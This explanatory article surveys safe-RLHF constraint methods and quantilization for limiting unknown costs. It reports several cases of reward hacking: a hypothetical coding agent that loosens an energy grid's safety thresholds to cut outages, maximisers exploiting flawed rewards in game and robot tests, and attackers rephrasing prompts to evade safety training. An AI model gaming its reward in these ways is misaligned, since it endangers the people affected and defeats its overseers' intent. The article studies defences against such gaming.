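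In 30 trials with 1,000 training prompts each and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. If it failed 10% of the time, the chance of 30 trials without a failure would be about 4%, so the result supports the guarantee. The researchers also ran one trial at each of five limits from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

### A fixed penalty and absolute labels

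Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

E[R(x, y)] − λ max(E[C(x, y)] − d, 0),

where d is now the limit itself. Unlike RePO, it averages the costs before removing negative values, so harmless answers can still offset harmful ones. Pandit and colleagues say explicitly that their objective enforces safety in expectation and not for each answer.

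In the original queue, the agent's best policy depends on whether costs are averaged before or after the penalty is applied. If λ is 2 and the penalty applies to the average excess over the budget, the agent does best by working fast on exactly a quarter of its tasks, because beyond that point each unit of cost adds 1 unit of reward but a penalty of 2. The fixed penalty makes the right mix the only best choice, which no multiplier could do. If the penalty applies to each task separately, a fast task is worth 10 − 2 × 3 = 4 and a careful one 6, so the agent never works fast.

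Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy under their penalty earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit. The policy trained with the penalty exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε, or twice that value if rewards can be negative. In practice they choose a moderate λ by experiment, so the bound on the excess may be loose.

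Pandit and colleagues also change how the cost model learns. When two harmless answers are ranked against each other, Safe RLHF's cost model has to learn a higher cost for one of them. A set of k answers gives k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, so the rankings can outweigh the labels. Pandit and colleagues use an example with five answers to show how this can give a safe answer a positive cost. They instead train the cost model on 2,500 answers, each labelled safe or unsafe on its own.

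The old cost model rated 94 of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model as safe, while the new one rated 786 as safe. Human experts confirmed that 714 of those 786 were safe. The new cost model also rated 898 of CS-RLHF's answers as safe, but the experts judged 56 of those unsafe. When people compared the two language models on 1,172 prompts, CS-RLHF won 59% of the comparisons for harmlessness, counting ties as half a win.

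### Comparing whole distributions

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the full distribution of a model's costs with that of a reference model, usually the model before safety training. The new model's costs are *stochastically smaller* if each quantile is at least as low as the same quantile for the reference model. The new model's answers then exceed any given level of harm no more often than the reference model's do.

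The RAD method calculates how much each quantile has improved and requires the improvements to add up to at least 10. It can give more weight to the highest quantiles, and one choice of weights corresponds to CVaR. RAD guarantees that the chosen risk measure falls by at least 10, minus any deterioration at other quantiles.

That deduction can be large. Suppose every answer from the reference model costs 0, while 90% of the new model's answers cost −20 and the other 10% cost 100. With equal weights, the improvements add up to 18 and meet the requirement, even though the worst tenth of answers is much worse. The researchers report that deterioration typically approaches zero as training converges, but the constraint does not enforce this.

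RAD also pools the costs of all prompts, so a safer answer to one prompt can still offset a less safe answer to another. Suppose the reference model's answers to two prompts cost −10 and +5, and the new model's answers cost +4 and −11. Both quantiles are lower, but the first prompt now gets an unsafe answer.

On a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, the CVaR version of RAD gave 97% safe answers, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the reference model. Other weightings gave between 88% and 96%. The judge was again the cost model used in training.

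### Applying the limit when the model answers

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the language model unchanged. Their method, LARA, fits a single multiplier λ on a small set of prompts. For each new prompt, the system can then sample several answers and return the one with the highest R − λC.

With enough calibration prompts and sampled answers, the fitted λ is probably close to the value at which the ideal policy's expected cost, averaged over both prompts and answers, equals the limit. This interpretation applies only to methods that score complete answers. The researchers describe λ as a heuristic when the system steers an answer word by word.

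In their tests, the fitted λ was 0.6 for Llama 3.2-3B. Smaller values broke the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. Safe RLHF still had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, LARA's ratings barely differed between λ values of 0, 0.6 and 2. The researchers attribute this to the judge's tendency to merge helpfulness and harmlessness, since its ratings for the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models. Even so, the similar ratings leave it unclear how much harm the multiplier prevents.

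### What random sampling does

A language model that samples its answers is a randomised policy, though mainly for reasons other than the safety limit. The earlier bound on randomisation applies if we treat each prompt as a state and each complete answer as an action. With one limit on expected cost and finitely many prompts and answers, some optimal policy gives a fixed answer to every prompt except at most one. Almost all compensation can therefore take place between prompts, with safer answers to some offsetting riskier answers to others, and turning off sampling would not prevent this.

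Most of the randomness comes from another part of the objective. To preserve the quality of the language, these methods also subtract a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original model's answer probabilities. For a given multiplier, the best policy is then

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp[ (R(x, y) − λC(x, y)) / β ],

where π₀ is the original model and ∝ means that the right side is rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. This penalty works much like the entropy bonus in the queue, because each λ now has exactly one best policy.

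But the new model can still give any answer that the original model could. Suppose the original model is equally likely to comply with a harmful request or refuse, and complying raises the reward by 2 and the cost by 4. With β = 1, the new model complies 12% of the time at λ = 1 and 0.25% of the time at λ = 2. No finite multiplier reduces this to zero, so an operator who needs every answer to be safe must add another safeguard, such as a filter that blocks unsafe answers.

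As with the queue agent, a test that always picks the more likely answer would find no harm even at λ = 1. Dai and colleagues' plots of reward and cost may have the same weakness, because the model picks the most likely next token at each step.

### Prompts chosen to cause harm

An average over training prompts offers little protection when an attacker chooses the prompts. Suppose a model's answers have a cost of −10 on 99% of prompts and +20 on the rest. Its average cost is −9.7, so it would easily pass HC-RLHF's test at a limit of 0. An attacker who sends only prompts from the remaining 1% raises the average cost to 20. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes that prompts have the same distribution in training and deployment, and that attackers can weaken the guarantee by rephrasing their requests. RAD's quantiles and LARA's multiplier also depend on the mix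 of prompts.

RePO's goal is stronger in this respect, because if every answer to every prompt in a set is safe, changing how often each prompt comes up cannot make the model unsafe. But this would not cover prompts outside the set, and RePO does not fully reach the goal even on ordinary test prompts.

Tests on hostile prompts give mixed results. On 120 prompts designed to get around safety training, CS-RLHF gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22, but these were scored by CS-RLHF's own cost model. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used to train RAD, GPT-4o-mini preferred the CVaR version of RAD in 28.6% of cases and Safe RLHF in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. A version of RAD that weights high costs more gradually had a clearer lead over Safe RLHF, 30.4% to 20.7%, while the version with equal weights did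 slightly worse than Safe RLHF.

These are fixed lists of prompts, but a real attacker can keep changing a prompt until it works. An attacker may need only one unsafe answer, and CS-RLHF gave 14. An attacker can also send the same prompt repeatedly, since even a small chance of a harmful answer adds up over many requests. Pandit and colleagues accept that their models may not stay safe as adversarial prompts evolve. They chose not to enforce the limit on every answer because training would then depend on the worst violation among all possible answers, which they consider brittle.

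## Randomising when the cost function is unknown

All the limits so far need a measurable cost, but nobody can list everything an agent might damage. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns that start when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. This raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout, which the reward does not account for.

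The owner can't set a budget for a cost that nobody has written down. But people have run the grid for years with acceptable results, and their record shows which actions are ordinary. A *quantilizer* limits unknown costs by using such a record to randomise its actions.

### Drawing from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor introduced the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The designer supplies an estimate of each action's utility and a *base distribution* p₀, which might give the probability that a person would take each action. The agent ranks the actions by estimated utility and keeps the best ones, up to a fraction q of the base probability. It then draws one of these at random, in proportion to p₀. With q = 1 the agent imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser.

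Suppose the owner of the original queue agent doesn't know what fast work costs, but trusts a person who works fast on 10% of tasks. With q = 0.5, the agent keeps half of the person's work, made up of all the fast work and some of the careful work, so it works fast on 20% of tasks. It earns 6.8 per task, compared with the person's 6.4. Whatever fast work costs, the agent's expected cost from it is twice the person's. If the cost is 4, as before, the agent's expected cost is 0.8 per task, within the budget of 1. An owner who knew the cost could have let the agent work fast on 25% of tasks.

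The general bound follows from the way the agent draws. An action it keeps rises in probability from p₀(a) to at most p₀(a)/q, and all other actions fall to zero. If P(a) is the new probability and c(a) is any cost that is never negative, then

Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p₀(a) c(a).

With q = 0.1, the expected cost is at most ten times that of the base distribution, and with q = 0.01 at most a hundred times. These bounds hold for every non-negative cost function, including ones nobody has thought of. If c is 1 for some disaster and 0 otherwise, the bound limits the probability of that disaster.

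Conditional value at risk (CVaR) gives a tighter bound. At worst, the agent's top fraction q is also the costliest fraction q of the base distribution, so the agent's expected cost is at most the average cost of that costliest fraction. If every base action costs 1 and q = 0.1, this bound is 1, whereas the earlier bound is 10.

### Why the choice has to be random

Suppose the owner knows only that the base distribution's expected cost is at most k, and requires the agent's expected cost to be at most k/q under every cost function consistent with that bound. Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected estimated utility of all policies that meet this requirement.

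Suppose a policy makes some action a more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution p₀ does. If only that action has a cost, and the cost is k/p₀(a), the expected cost is exactly k under p₀ but more than k/q under the policy. To guarantee an expected cost of at most k/q for every cost function that averages at most k under p₀, a policy must therefore give each action a probability of at most p₀(a)/q. The best policy under these caps is the quantilizer, which gives the highest-ranked action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next, until the probabilities add up to 1.

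A deterministic agent gives one action a probability of 1, so it passes only if the base distribution gives that action a probability of at least q. This is rare when there are many possible actions. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, notes that with a continuous range of actions, each action has a base probability of zero, so the possible loss from any deterministic choice is unlimited. The same is true of an agent that picks the action with the best weighted sum of estimated utility and similarity to human behaviour.

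When the cost function is unknown, noise in the environment can't replace the coin. The result that allows this in an atomless MDP covers only finitely many known costs. If a random reading determines the agent's action, one possible cost function assigns a cost to exactly the action that each reading leads to, so the agent incurs a cost every time.

### One disaster among a hundred actions

Suppose an agent has 100 actions, all equally likely under the base distribution, with estimated utilities of 1, 2, 3, up to 100. One action is disastrous, but the agent doesn't know which. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest estimate, so if that action is the disastrous one, disaster is certain. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 picks at random from the top ten, so the probability of disaster is 10% if the disastrous action is among them and zero otherwise.

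The table shows the worst case, in which the disaster is among the actions the agent keeps. The last two columns show the average estimated utility minus the expected cost of the disaster.

| q | Average estimated utility | Chance of disaster | Net result if it costs 50 | Net result if it costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50.5 | 1% | 50 | 45.5 |
| 0.5 | 75.5 | 2% | 74.5 | 65.5 |
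| 0.1 | 95.5 | 10% | 90.5 | 45.5 |
| 0.01 (maximiser) | 100 | 100% | 50 | −400 |

With q = 0.1, the agent gets about nine tenths of the utility that maximising would gain over imitation. Whether this is worth the risk depends on the cost of the disaster. At a cost of 50, q = 0.1 gives the best result, but at a cost of 500, q = 0.1 is no better than imitation and the best q is about 0.3. So the owner still needs a rough idea of how much harm the base distribution does. The 2017 paper *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* applied quantilizing to agents whose observed reward may be wrong, but left open how an agent could set its own threshold as it learns.

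### Ten choices in a row

The protection weakens quickly when an agent quantilizes each step of a run separately. Suppose it makes ten choices, each between two options that are equally likely under the base distribution. With q = 0.5, it always picks the better option, as a maximiser would. It therefore always produces the same sequence, which the base distribution would produce on average once in 1,024 runs. In general, quantilizing ten steps at q = 0.5 can make a sequence up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times more likely.

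This matters when harm comes from a combination of steps, such as ten ordinary payments that together empty an account. If the costs of the steps add up and each depends only on that step's choice, the expected total is at most twice the base distribution's.

The agent can instead quantilize once, over whole policies for the run. No sequence then becomes more than twice as likely as under the base distribution, but the agent gains much less than by quantilizing each step. If the better option earns 1 and the other 0, over ten steps the agent earns an average of 5 by sampling from the base distribution, 10 by quantilizing each step, and about 6.2 by drawing from the best half of all sequences. Over 1,000 steps, the figures are 500, 1,000 and about 513. With a fixed q for the whole run, the percentage gain over the base distribution is therefore small when the run is long.

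### Quantilizing in a Markov decision process

Vanessa Kosoy's extension to MDPs lies between these two approaches. The unknown cost is a non-negative penalty on each state, summed over time with the same discounting as the reward. The agent knows only that a trusted base policy has an expected penalty of at most 1. Assuming the worst penalty that fits this knowledge, the agent maximises its expected reward minus η times its expected penalty. The designer chooses η to set how much the penalty matters.

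The worst penalty falls entirely on the state whose share of time has grown by the largest factor. If the base policy spends 1% of its time in a state and the new policy spends 5% there, the worst-case expected penalty is at least 5. Kosoy's *computing an exact quantilal policy* uses this to turn the problem into a linear programme. In the notation used earlier for occupancy measures, with x₀(s) for the base policy's share of time in state s, the programme is:

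maximise Σ r(s) x(s, a) − ηm

subject to the flow equations, x(s, a) ≥ 0, and

Σₐ x(s, a) ≤ m x₀(s), for every state s.

Here m is the largest factor by which any state's share grows. The agent must never enter a state that the base policy never visits. Dividing the shares gives the policy, as with a known cost, and the whole computation takes polynomial time. Some Markov policy is always optimal, and with the usual discounting some stationary policy is optimal too. But the agent may have to randomise much more than under a single budget, because each state now has its own limit.

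The penalty on each state covers a harmful combination of steps only if the state records the combination. In the example with ten choices, the state would have to include every choice so far, which gives 1,024 possible endings. Leaving out earlier choices makes the problem smaller, but the penalty then no longer covers harmful combinations.

### What the base distribution has to provide

*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks, "Where do 'trusted' distributions come from?" It compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. The draw is safe only because nearly all the apples are good. If people cause a serious accident once in 10,000 decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may cause one in every 1,000. A model that imitates people may also make mistakes they wouldn't, and the quantilizer can multiply those too.

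The bound assumes that the estimate may overstate an action's value but never understates it. If actions can also have hidden benefits, so that their true value exceeds the estimate by up to b, the base distribution may look acceptable only because hidden benefits in its lower-ranked actions offset hidden costs in its highest-ranked ones. The quantilizer samples only the highest-ranked actions, so it keeps those costs but loses the benefits that offset them. Carey proves a guarantee for this case in which the worst possible result is lower by a further b(1 − q)/q.

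In the example with 100 actions and a disaster that costs 50, an agent with q = 0.1 had a worst-case result of 90.5. If the other 90 actions may each have a hidden benefit of 10, its worst case falls to 0.5, while imitation still guarantees 50. With no limit on hidden benefits, only imitation has any guarantee. MIRI likewise notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility. This could well be true of decisions with large effects far in the future, even if they look routine.

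### Tests on games and simulated robots

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks in which the agent's reward differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards but earned reward for leaning forwards. In the third, a pinball game, the agent could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. People supplied between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations per task. The quantilizers learned to imitate the top-scoring fraction of these, while other agents learned to maximise the flawed reward or imitate all the demonstrations.

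The maximisers exploited the flawed reward in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them each time. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, and it needed q = 0.01, or about 38 demonstrations, to do so. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theory offers a useful guarantee.

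The hopping result is also weak evidence for randomising. The agent used the average of the movements its network predicted, rather than drawing movements at random, so its success probably came from imitating better demonstrations.

### Sampling several answers and keeping a good one

*Best-of-N* sampling, already used with language models, is close to quantilizing. The model produces N answers and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The system can return only answers the model has produced, so no answer becomes more than N times as likely as in a single draw. Best-of-N therefore has the same cost bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/N, and by Taylor's theorem it can't have a higher expected score. In the example with 100 actions, the best of ten draws averages 91.4, compared with 95.5 for the quantilizer.

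A system can closely approximate quantilizing by sampling 1,000 answers and picking one at random from the top 100. This is practical for short answers but takes a lot of compute for runs that last hours. According to a comment in Forethought's newsletter, training a quantilizer is an open problem.

Recent experiments support choosing randomly among several high-scoring candidates, though the gains are modest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) considers a score that is misleading only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. A tuned random choice then earns about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once N reaches about 50. If the score always conflicts with the true reward, the best policy is the original model. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a similar random choice among 75 candidate actions for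 robots that follow written instructions. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Some settings raised this by eight or nine percentage points, but no setting was best for both task completion and safety under every kind of scoring error.

The penalty that keeps a language model close to its original version during training is usually on the KL divergence, the average logarithm of P(a)/p₀(a). Marklund and colleagues prove that penalising KL divergence from a base policy can make even a poor objective useful. Without the penalty, under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the same objective causes a catastrophe. But their result shows only that a suitable objective and penalty exist. The penalty also protects much less against rare disasters than Taylor's cap does. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster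 to at most one in 100,000, while a policy with the same KL divergence from the base could raise it to about 20%.

### Setting the cap from data

Sometimes the owner can't predict the cost of a new action but can record what past actions cost. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to decide how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. The method caps each action's probability at β times its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. β starts at a very cautious value and rises for as long as the estimated cost stays within the limit. The estimate reweights the recorded costs to match the new policy and adds an allowance for the worst possible cost of the next action.

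Rescaling can push an action well above β times its original probability, so the data matter more here than the cap. The expected cost exceeds the limit by at most a small term that depends on how much a single record can change the choice of β. In a test on designing artificial sequences that imitate biological molecules, more than 80% of the uncontrolled policy's proposals were invalid. The control kept this share near the chosen limit, and moderate limits led to slightly better designs, probably because the agent wasted fewer trials.

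Prinster and colleagues note that their guarantee is an average over situations and data, so it is less informative about a single decision. The same is true of Taylor's bound, and this limitation matters most when the decision is irreversible. In the example with 100 actions, an owner who lets the agent choose once may face a 10% chance of disaster, with no later draws to make up for it. To keep that chance below one in a million at q = 0.1, the base distribution's chance of disaster has to be below one in ten million, which is very hard to confirm by testing.
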